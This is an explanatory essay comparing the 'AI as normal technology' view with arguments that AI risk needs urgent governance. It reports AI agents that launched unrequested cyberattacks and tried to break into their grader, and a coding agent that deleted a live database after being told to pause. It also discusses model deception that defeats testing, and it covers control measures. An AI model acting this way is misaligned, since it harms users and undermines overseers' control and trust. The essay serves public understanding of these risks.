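# Do current AI risks call for urgent attention from leaders, or is AI a normal technology that can be managed?

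## What exactly is in dispute?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require human thought, such as translating, programming or planning. Nearly all informed people expect it to change the world considerably, but they disagree about what kind of technology it is, and therefore about what governments should do and how soon. Some regard it as powerful but ordinary, like electricity or the internet, with harms that institutions can handle as they appear. Others think its most advanced forms could become dangerous faster than institutions can react, so binding safeguards have to come first. Outsiders find the dispute hard to follow, partly because both sides use a few technical words loosely and partly because they agree on more than their slogans suggest.

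### The systems at issue

Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems developers build on them. A model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on huge amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI without a threshold of size or computing power, because the boundary shifts with technical progress and with the tools and permissions people give a model.

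An AI agent is a model that has been given tools and a goal, and that plans and carries out tasks of many steps with little human intervention. OpenAI sells agents under the name "dots", and in December 2026 it opened them to its ordinary paying subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that at the launch in September the company said the agents could also make travel arrangements and debug computer systems. These are the company's descriptions of its own product. The approval step in the television example still matters, because somebody has to decide how much an agent may do before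 a person must agree.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims other than those its developers or users intended. (An "aim" here is the outcome toward which the system's actions tend, and doesn't imply an inner life.) The problem arises from training. A company can write down how its model should behave and train it accordingly, but, as Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI 2027*, it cannot look inside the model to confirm that the training worked. In misuse, by contrast, the system does what its user wants, and the user wants something bad.

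The case that people now cite most often involved OpenAI's agents and is named after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes how the agents launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The episode injured nobody and did little economic damage. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, but he adds that milder incidents of this kind have happened at his own company. Other failures are harder to classify. The World Internet Conference recounts that in July 2025 an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes. The outcome alone does not show whether the agent was pursuing the wrong goal or simply made a mistake.

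The last term, recursive self-improvement, means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the effect with a multiplier. If AI assistance lets a company make in one week the progress in training methods that would otherwise take a week and a half, the multiplier is 1.5. If the cost of training a model of a given quality would halve every year without AI assistance, a multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days. This pace could not last forever. If human researchers would have run into diminishing returns after five to ten years, AI at that speed would run into them after 18 to 37 days. But years of progress in a month would be alarming even if progress then slowed.

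People disagree about how far this has gone. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that it was starting to happen across the industry and that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. Two months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reported that when they set leading agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Both reports may be right, because Kapoor and his co-authors grant that AI has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to verify, and much of the work of building a model is probably of that sort.

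### What each side holds

The normal technology view takes its name from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. That September they restated its core in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), which describes a long causal chain between a more capable model and a changed society. They argue that benefits and harms arrive when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, so individuals, firms and governments have many chances to shape what happens. They expect this to hold even if AI begins to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system and a better design would not remove them.

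The prompt-governance view holds that binding safeguards must be in place before the evidence of severe harm is complete. It has no single founding text, and its supporters want different things. The *AI 2027* forecasting team expects AI to reach superintelligence, meaning that it would far exceed the best human performance in most important fields, and expects the effects over the next decade to exceed those of the Industrial Revolution. Amodei wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. The World Internet Conference forecasts no dates, but its contributors ask for testing before deployment wherever the consequences might be widespread and hard to reverse. One can therefore want early safeguards without expecting superintelligence soon.

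The two views are not exact opposites, since one is chiefly about what AI is and how it will spread, and the other is about when rules should arrive. In November 2025, members of the two camps set out where they agree in a joint piece for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI is a normal technology as long as it falls short of what they called strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning systems that learn, adapt, act on their own and coordinate with one another at least as well as the most able humans. They also agreed that if such systems came into use within ten years, the world would not be normal at all.

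They disagree about whether that will happen. Three of the *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build it in a laboratory, because they think it would need long contact with the real world, which would limit the pace. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team names recursive self-improvement as the key point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

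### Three claims under one name

Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI is normal technology" is a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that present AI is a tool which people can and should control, and that treating it as a humanlike intelligence is neither accurate nor useful. The prediction is that transformative effects will take decades and that people and organisations will stay in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor offer this as the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it. The prescription is to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They advise against drastic measures, which they think would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

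A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. *AI 2027* more or less accepts the description but rejects the prediction. A reader could also accept the prediction but reject the prescription. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, observes that new technologies normally go through a period of safety chaos before regulation catches up, as American meatpacking and coal mining did. A minister who expects AI to follow that path might conclude that miners should have been protected sooner, and so legislate early. Someone else might expect superintelligence within ten years and still put money into resilience, because stronger defences against cyberattack are worth having whichever forecast comes true.

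The three parts also need different evidence. Anyone can check the description against current AI, and it needs checking often, since the essay appeared well before agents like OpenAI's reached the public. The prediction has to be checked against what happens later. The prescription depends on how much harm would come from being wrong in either direction, and judging that takes values as well as facts.

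Many readers have wrongly taken the word "normal" to mean that the essay plays AI down. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, both of which were major developments. They have since written that their point is not "nothing to see here, move along", and that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the title. They argue that AI's social effects are harder to foresee than its technical progress, and that this makes AI a *more* serious challenge for policymakers, who must react quickly to things that nobody predicted. They give the example of harm from chatbots flattering their users, which surprised most observers. By November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues were calling for "dramatic institutional change". Readers have also misjudged the other side, who presented *AI 2027* as a forecast, not a recommendation. They later added a note that 2027 had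 been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

### How the dispute took its present form

The public argument took shape in 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause on giant AI experiments. On 30 May, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The two camps' main reference texts appeared within a fortnight of each other in 2025, *AI 2027* on 3 April and "AI as Normal Technology" on 15 April. The Hugging Face incident and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation then caused renewed alarm in September 2026. Amodei now called for a slower pace, though he thinks a pause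 in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to learn much from. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had responded favourably, but objected that the industry should not be left to police itself and that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, was more sceptical of the alarm, and counted a similar surge at least once a year since the 2023 letter. In November Amodei followed up with principles for legislation.

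### How often, how bad, how likely, how soon

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating four properties of a harm as if they were the same. Frequency is how often the harm occurs. Severity is how bad it is. Likelihood is the chance that it will happen in a given future period, which can be substantial even if it has never happened before. Urgency is how soon a response has to begin. The fact that AI has caused no catastrophe does not by itself show that leaders can wait, and the fact that a catastrophe would be terrible does not by itself show that they must act this year.

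Under the World Internet Conference's workable definition, urgency depends jointly on the harms already occurring, how fast they spread, and how long action can still prevent or reverse them at acceptable cost. The Conference judges potential consequences separately, by how far they reach, how long they last and whether anyone can undo them.

Two invented cases show that a problem's urgency can differ greatly from its severity. In the first, criminals use a cloned voice to pose as a water company and persuade people to pay a false bill of $20. Each victim suffers little, but the number of calls doubles every day, and the telephone companies can block them only this week, before the criminals spread the calls across thousands of numbers. The response is urgent even though the harm is mild. In the second, engineers find that an AI system that schedules dam inspections has been underestimating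 corrosion. If nobody corrects this, the dam could fail in about twenty years and drown a town. The engineers must still act, but they have time to inspect the structure, get a second opinion and budget for repairs. If the dam could fail next spring instead, the harm would be just as severe, but they would have to start work today.

By combining urgency with potential consequences, the World Internet Conference arrives at four typical situations, each with its own priority.

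| Situation | Priority |
|---|---|
| Urgent, with fairly local effects | Respond quickly and contain the spread |
| Widespread effects that build up gradually, with a long window | Monitor over years and adjust in good time |
| Urgent, with widespread effects that are hard to reverse | Test before deployment and keep the means to intervene |
| Less urgent, local and easy to correct | Manage routinely and review from time to time |

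The scheme is qualitative, with no numerical thresholds. It also doesn't rate likelihood separately, which is a gap because an almost impossible disaster should not outrank one that is merely improbable. Its first ingredient gives little help with harms that have never occurred. The urgency of those harms has to depend on how fast they would spread and how much time leaders would have to act, and the two camps disagree sharply about the time available. Leaders will usually have time to watch and correct if a long chain of human decisions separates a new capability from its effects. But if AI comes to do most AI research, that time could shrink to weeks, and safeguards that governments had not already prepared would come too late.

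## Why expect AI to be a manageable technology?

Whether leaders have time to respond to AI depends largely on how a technology gets from the laboratory into ordinary life. In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may keep getting more capable indefinitely. They argue that this would not suddenly transform the economy, because people and organisations change slowly. They also argue that it would not take control away from people, because there are many ways to control a machine that don't depend on its training having worked. In restating their position, they point out that the two arguments hardly overlap, so it is coherent to accept one and doubt the other.

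### From invention to diffusion

They divide the path into four steps. Invention is the development of new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns a method into a product. Adoption is when a person or firm decides to use the product, and diffusion is the wider process in which organisations, laws and habits change around it. Paul Ohm, a legal scholar who reviewed the pair's work for Jotwell in June 2026, gives an example from law. A new version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

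Something different slows each step. Narayanan summarised the scheme of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay in slides for the World Bank:

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of whether professionals work better with the tool | Unreliability, and the last stretch between a model and a working product |
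| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The historical model for this view is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, and electric motors date from the same decade. But according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which draws on the economic historian Paul David, almost forty years passed before the effects appeared in productivity figures. Owners gained little from adding electricity to existing factories. The gains came in the 1920s, once firms had redesigned their factories around production lines. The new layouts gave workers more autonomy, so firms also had to change how they hired and trained people, and they could learn how only through trial and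 error, industry by industry. Steam followed a similar course. The IMF (2025), citing the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, dates its gains to after 1830, because the industries that used steam were at first too small a part of the economy to raise overall productivity much.

These cases are good evidence about productivity but weaker evidence about harm, since a technology can injure people long before it raises output. Software also doesn't require new buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this. In the 1990s, they note, high prices and slow connections gave people years to get used to the internet, whereas a new AI capability now reaches users as soon as a company releases it. They think this has made diffusion slightly faster, and that it feels much faster because everyone has to keep deciding whether to use AI. But people who have access to a new capability don't necessarily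 use it, and they still have to change how they work.

Narayanan and Kapoor make their most modest claims about methods, where AI moves fastest. They do see some obstacles to progress. Researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers, and AI researchers publish a great many. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that their case would hold even if methods could improve arbitrarily fast, because the later steps would still take time.

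### Why a capable model is not yet a useful product

AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of play against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took over two decades. Unlike a lost game, a crash can kill, so developers could make each round of driving only somewhat larger than the last. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two separate delays. Developers have to wait for data from real failures, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

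Narayanan and Kapoor call the general problem the capability-reliability gap. It affects AI agents too, because even a wrongly booked trip costs enough that nobody wants an agent to learn by making mistakes with real customers. A lot of the knowledge an agent would need is also unwritten and held by people in a particular hospital or firm. Privacy rules may prevent those organisations from sharing it, so agents have to learn it again in each sector and sometimes in each workplace.

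Test scores hide this gap. GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is not answering exam questions. The essay argues more generally that the tasks easiest to mark are the least like professional work. For example, sorting legal requests by area of law has right answers, while preparing a filing involves judgement on which good lawyers disagree. Automating the preparation of filings would change the profession far more.

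In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) reported that accuracy rose sharply across models that companies had released over about two years, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. His rule of thumb is that no agent can yet be general-purpose, do high-stakes work and run without supervision all at once. He expects and hopes that this limit will loosen. Unreliability slows AI down only until somebody fixes it, so the limit cannot be relied on to last.

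One of the original examples is already out of date. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor cited the systems that recommend posts on social media, where programmers still had to write about a million lines of code around the AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response from 2026, objects that some companies now write very little code by hand, and that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code. The objection is right about coding. Narayanan answered in Seoul that writing and debugging code had only ever been about a third of a software engineer's work. Engineers also have to find out what customers need, plan what to build, test and maintain the result, and understand it well enough to take responsibility for it. He thinks AI is shrinking the coding part of the job while the work before and after it grows.

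### Intelligence and power

The safety half of the case distinguishes intelligence from power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but accumulated knowledge and tools have given them the power to alter the planet's climate. They argue that ranking species by intelligence, with mice at the bottom and future AI far above us, therefore measures the wrong thing. We should worry instead that AI will become more capable, that its capability will bring it power, and that this power will lead to a loss of human control.

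People can try to break that sequence in two places. Those who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone could keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they focus on alignment, or methods for making a system's aims match human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor are doubtful about alignment but fairly confident about withholding power, since a model gets its accounts, permissions and equipment from people.

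They also think that intelligence runs into limits outside the machine. Testing a new medical treatment often takes thousands of patients and ten to fifteen years, no matter how clever the drug's designer is. Nobody will predict the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is useless. Narayanan said in Seoul that a surprising number of tasks are like predicting the weather, with inherent limits that people have almost reached.

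From this, the original essay predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts both predictions among those that events have falsified or soon will. The essay deserves credit for making a forecasting prediction that can be tested. A clear and lasting lead for AI over a good human team would refute it, but a draw would not.

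The same response also disputes the distinction between intelligence and power. It argues that the two have always gone together, because people used their intelligence to develop tools, and that although the most powerful people aren't the cleverest, they hire clever people. An AI system could hire people too, as well as other AI systems. The response also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with "people using AI", so that every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in people. Chess players once made a similar argument. For years after Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he maintained that a human and a computer together would beat the best computer, but from about 2013 the human added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted chess as a game decided by speed. In reply, the response cites the prediction of protein structures, where it puts human accuracy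 at about 40% and that of the AI system AlphaFold at about 90%, and mathematical proofs, where people were evidently not near any natural limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor had replied to an earlier version of this criticism, from Scott Alexander of the *AI 2027* team, that they never took human ability to be fixed, since better data, training and tools, including AI, raise it. That is fair, but it doesn't answer the chess example, where the tool improved until it no longer needed its user. The distinction between intelligence and power still holds, but whether AI is manageable then depends on whether people will withhold power from capable systems. People already hand over a little when they let an agent pursue refunds for them.

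### Control as a growing share of work

Debates about controlling AI often get stuck between two extremes. At one, the model makes the safety decisions itself, and everything depends on its training. At the other, a person approves every action, which wastes most of the benefit of automation, so the approver turns into a rubber stamp or the firm loses business to a less careful competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor put most of their faith in the methods in between, many of which engineers already use for other machines:

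- Auditors check a system before deployment and at intervals afterwards, and monitors alert a person when its behaviour departs from what they expect.
- A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker stops it when it crosses a set threshold.
- Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets access only to what its job requires. An agent that books travel would have no way into the payroll.
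- Designers can make actions reversible, so that a mistake costs an afternoon instead of a database.

AI safety research has added other methods of control, such as using a simpler, more dependable model to oversee a more capable one. None of these methods requires a scientific breakthrough, which is why the two authors say in their restatement that control without alignment doesn't "even seem particularly hard".

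Narayanan and Kapoor predict that supervising AI systems will become much of what people do for a living. Before the Industrial Revolution most jobs were manual labour, whereas a factory worker today largely monitors and adjusts machines. They cite Karen Levy's account of lorry drivers, who also inspect the vehicle, keep food at the right temperature, secure loads, make repairs and deal with paperwork. Much of that will be harder to automate than motorway driving. People will also have to work at telling AI systems exactly what they want, as they already do when they commission software. By 2026 Narayanan was comparing the knowledge worker to a crane operator, who stays in charge of the machine that does the lifting.

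Market forces are supposed to bring most of this about, with help from regulation, because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth using. The essay acknowledges an "ever-present temptation" to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, but predicts that the resulting risks will discourage firms from going too far. This works if the firm that takes the risk also pays for the accident, but firms often don't.

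### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think that those who build and deploy AI are chiefly responsible for preventing **accidents**, and that safety regulation is needed where the market gives them too little incentive. They acknowledge some exceptions. For example, one company's agent might come to control almost every consumer device and then destroy data on a catastrophic scale, and the company's later bankruptcy would not make up for the harm. They see this as a reason to prevent such concentration.

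An **arms race**, as Narayanan and Kapoor use the term, is a contest in which competitors deploy increasingly powerful AI without adequate oversight. Races like this have been common in other industries. American clothing factories neglected fire safety in the early twentieth century, and steamboats and early aviation had similar histories. In each case companies could leave others to bear the consequences of their poor safety, and the race ended when regulation made the companies bear them. Self-driving cars are an encouraging modern example. Waymo had the most cautious reputation and came out ahead, Cruise lost its licence and then its business, and Uber had to sell a unit with a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped to cause these results. But four companies are a small sample, and the fourth, Tesla, had been aggressive and had not yet suffered much for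 it.

The essay also gives the discouraging example of social media. Companies raced to make their feeds more compelling, and regulators were slow to respond, partly because it is harder to trace a harm to a feed than a crash to a car. Harms from AI will be easy to trace in some uses and hard to trace in others. The essay expects little racing between countries to deploy accident-prone AI, since the country that deploys it suffers most of the accidents. Countries similarly had an arms race in nuclear weapons but not in nuclear power. The analysis leaves out military AI, which is a large omission for a government reader.

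Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most of the defence against **misuse** has to lie outside the model, or "downstream" of it. A criminal who wants to break into a company may use AI to find employees' public posts, write each of them a convincing email, and sort through the stolen passwords. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a fraudster or a marketing department, so refusing all such requests would make the model useless, and granting them would help criminals. Downstream defences against this kind of attack include email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training. Against biological weapons, they would include controls on materials and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do, as Google has done with open-source software.

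Slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to retrain staff or redesign a factory. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this limit in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), their reply to Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view of the labour market but not their view of safety. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well defenders prepare. Attackers had the advantage for a time in the early internet, when fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect another rough transition, in which schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They consider misuse manageable if someone prepares the defences, and they complain that governments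 mostly haven't.

*AI as Normal Technology* describes catastrophic **misalignment** as by far the most speculative of the four risks. It calls a risk speculative when the true risk may be zero and research could find out. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements settled the matter. No such measurement could settle an analyst's estimate that the risk of nuclear war in the next decade is 10%. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI resembles the nuclear case more closely.

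Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody would give a misaligned AI the chance to take over the world's resources, as the system in the standard story does to make more paperclips. A robot sent to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" would be sent back for repair the same day if it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips. Organisations give a system important tasks only after it has behaved well in minor ones. This safeguard could fail if a system behaves well only while someone is testing it, and researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an important engineering problem, and one where developers have an advantage because they can examine the system's internals. They also expect the defences against human attackers to work against misaligned AI.

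The Hugging Face incident poses a problem for the argument about earning trust, because OpenAI's agents went astray during a graded task rather than after years of promotion to positions of responsibility. The damage was small, as one would hope if defences outside the model were working, but a single incident can't show that they would hold against a more capable system.

The essay also describes risks short of catastrophe, including entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance, lost occupations, inequality and the decline of the free press. If AI is normal technology, these risks matter more than the catastrophic ones, because they come from people using AI to pursue their own interests, just as factory owners pursued theirs in the Industrial Revolution.

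### How the position has moved

The restatement of September 2025 mostly cleared up misunderstandings. Interest in the essay had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5, released that summer, disappointed many users. Narayanan and Kapoor told these new supporters that they might have misunderstood it. The thesis had never been that AI would stop improving, so the quality of a new model was not evidence for or against it. They also explained why the original essay said so little about recursive self-improvement: they expected the external limits to hold regardless, and they thought the field was nowhere close to achieving it. They warned that the parts of their framework are so closely connected that if it is wrong, it is probably wrong as a whole.

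By the Seoul keynote of 9 July 2026, Narayanan was opening with the condition that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He took seriously the companies that say they are racing towards it, but he was not very worried. He said people use the phrase for anything from a program that tries small changes and keeps those that work to a replacement for the hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide whose ideas feed into AI. He expected early versions to improve what is easy to check, such as speed and efficiency, and to struggle with creativity. He called his views on creativity hypotheses, and AI's mathematical results since then have cast some doubt on them, although proofs are among the easiest kinds of work to check.

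He then distinguished four developments that people often treat as one: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence. He thinks none of them implies any of the others. He agreed in one sense with people who say artificial general intelligence is already here, because he thinks today's models could transform the economy without further improvement, as people remove the obstacles to using them over a couple of decades.

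In October the argument reached a general audience through The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), a *New York Times* interview with Narayanan titled after the essay's central distinction. Klein introduced the choice as between seeing AI as a kind of "alien mind", to which no historical analogy applies, and seeing it as close enough to past revolutions that they provide a road map.

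The November statement, with Rishi Bommasani as a third author, has four theses. Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology. Human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than technical progress does. Institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. And alignment is only one of many defences against AI's risks, while resilience is the most neglected and should become central. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing professions and procedures from disruption. They include some of the AI industry's fiercest critics in the first group because those critics also see the speed of AI progress as what matters.

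Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people expect AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, and others reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the reply, but then ask how to make trials faster. Their account of how technology spreads hasn't changed since April 2025, but their attitude has. They now want to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement regularly, as an early warning, and to remove some of the obstacles that slow AI down. Where those reforms succeed, people who found the delays reassuring can no longer rely on them.

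### If AI could do everything

Critics object to the view on several grounds, and Morris (2026), in *VET*, groups "AI Normalcy" with hype, doom and denial as stances that exaggerate some things about AI. The most basic objection is that AI is more general than earlier technologies. A car provides transport, whereas AI might eventually do any job. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sets this out as a short proof. Suppose that AI does everything better than a person, and that whoever does a job better ends up doing it. Then AI takes all the existing jobs and any new ones this creates, such as managing other AI systems. AI could learn these jobs because companies can pay people to record themselves at work and train the next model on the recordings. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* makes a similar argument from history. When machines replaced muscle, people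 moved to work that needed brains, and it is not obvious what work they would move to next.

The proof is valid, so the conclusion depends on whether AI will do everything better. Narayanan and Kapoor reply first that whatever AI automates becomes cheap, and people turn to what remains scarce. That doesn't help if nothing remains scarce. Their evidence from particular occupations is more interesting. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but the number of radiologists has since grown. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan adds that nobody seems to have identified a capability at which radiologists still beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. If so, AI could do every task in a job better than people and still not replace them. But one profession with heavy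 regulation and rising demand is weak evidence for a claim about all work.

Their other reply is that society can choose how much control to give AI. In Seoul, Narayanan said that a future in which AI owns and runs companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian even if the AI were aligned, because of what it would do to human dignity and democratic government. He said that people who treat this future as inevitable and hope that alignment will make it safe are giving up before the fight has started. They thereby concede that AI might be able to manage a company, and rely on law and politics to prevent it. Law and politics might succeed, but if AI managers were cheaper and better than human ones, every company and every country would be under pressure to use them, and Narayanan himself expects the fight to be hard.

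### The median and the worst case

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is a median, so the outcome is as likely to be more extreme as less, and a leader responsible for public safety has to consider the whole range. People insure their houses against fire even though most houses never burn down. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right about the labour market of 2035, but that the more important question is whether AI could change human life more than any earlier technology. It adds that a slow transformation can still be unlike all earlier ones. Prospect (2025) objected early on that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. If so, history is a worse guide to the extreme outcomes than to those near the median.

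They answer that nobody can give usable probabilities for the extreme outcomes. An insurer prices a house fire from records of many similar houses, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. AI catastrophe has no such records or rules, so experts' estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer measures that help whichever forecast is right, and they take the worst cases into account by recommending that society prepare for shocks. Ohm defends them for a different reason. He thinks the word "normal" rightly puts the burden of proof on those who say the coming decades will be unlike anything before.

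That rule is sensible for deciding what to believe, but less clearly right for deciding what to do. We don't usually make people who live downstream of a dam prove that it will fail before we take precautions. If the odds of catastrophe are unknowable, leaders can't treat them as negligible. The median forecast is useful for planning schools, taxes and training, but it doesn't settle how much to guard against a catastrophe.

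### "Normal" as a political word

Audrey Watters, a long-standing critic of education technology, objects from the opposite side in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk of 23 November. She agrees that predictions of extinction exaggerate what AI can do and leave people with no say in the matter, but she thinks the word "normal" has a similar effect. It places AI among technologies whose arrival is treated as inevitable progress, which makes AI look like something to adapt to. She cites the historian David Noble, who argued in *Forces of Production* that scientists and engineers work in line with the interests of owners and government agencies rather than as neutral servants of progress. She says the public does have a choice, although people who predict doom and people who predict abundance both tell it otherwise. She also asks what had changed since *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and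 Kapoor's 2024 book.

Part of Watters's criticism is wrong. The essay explicitly rejects the idea that technology determines its own future, and its authors have never called AI mundane, though Watters says they do. The book doesn't show that they changed their minds either. Ohm, who read it alongside the essays, found that it scornfully criticized older predictive systems, of the kind vendors sell to courts and employers, but was already surprisingly hopeful about generative AI.

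Her question about power is harder to dismiss, and Ohm, who admires the essay, raises it too. He thinks the essay relies too heavily on resilience and says too little about how AI will strengthen companies and people who are already too powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor share more of this worry than their critics acknowledge. On one of the World Bank slides, they urge the audience to fear unchecked capitalism instead of superintelligence. But they generally assume that AI should spread and that institutions should change to make good use of it, and the November statement criticises those who make preserving the status quo a goal in itself. On this view, a teachers' union or town council that would rather not have AI in its schools is mainly an obstacle, even though it may have considered the matter and decided against AI.

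## Why do others say that leaders must act now?

The normal technology view depends on there being time to learn, as factory owners had with electricity. People who hold the prompt-governance view doubt that frontier AI will allow so long an apprenticeship, and some fear that nobody will be able to correct the first serious mistake. They differ on a lot else, but most of them rely on some version of six premises:

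1. The capabilities of AI are growing fast.
2. AI may soon speed up its own development.
3. Developers cannot yet reliably make models pursue the aims they intend.
4. Competition rewards haste.
5. Some of the possible harms are irreversible.
6. Laws and institutions take years to build.

These premises support two separate worries. One is misuse, the first of the three kinds of harm that Geoffrey Hinton describes in the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026). The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them.

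| Premise | Urgency about misuse | Urgency about loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fast progress | Essential: better models give attackers new abilities | Essential: people can still stop a weak system |
| 2. Self-acceleration | Unnecessary, though it would shorten the warning | Sets the timetable: without it, leaders probably have longer |
| 3. Unreliable alignment | Unnecessary: an obedient model also obeys criminals | Essential |
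| 4. Competition | Helps to explain weak safeguards | Helps to explain why companies may not solve the problem alone |
| 5. Irreversible harm | Essential for biological weapons, not for fraud | Essential |
| 6. Slow institutions | Essential | Essential |

An official who doubts that AI will ever pursue aims of its own therefore still has to deal with half of the case for acting now. The argument about loss of control needs more premises, so it has more ways to be wrong, and its conclusion is not certain even if each premise is likely. If its six premises were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only about 26%. The premises actually depend on one another, and even a one-in-four chance that the argument is sound would be a good reason to prepare.

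### Who is making the case

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories weren't asking for a slowdown yet. OpenAI, which endorsed the letter as a company, expected the need to arise "at some point in the future". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that if companies and governments don't lay the groundwork in advance, they may be unable to coordinate at all, or may have to do it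 by much worse means.

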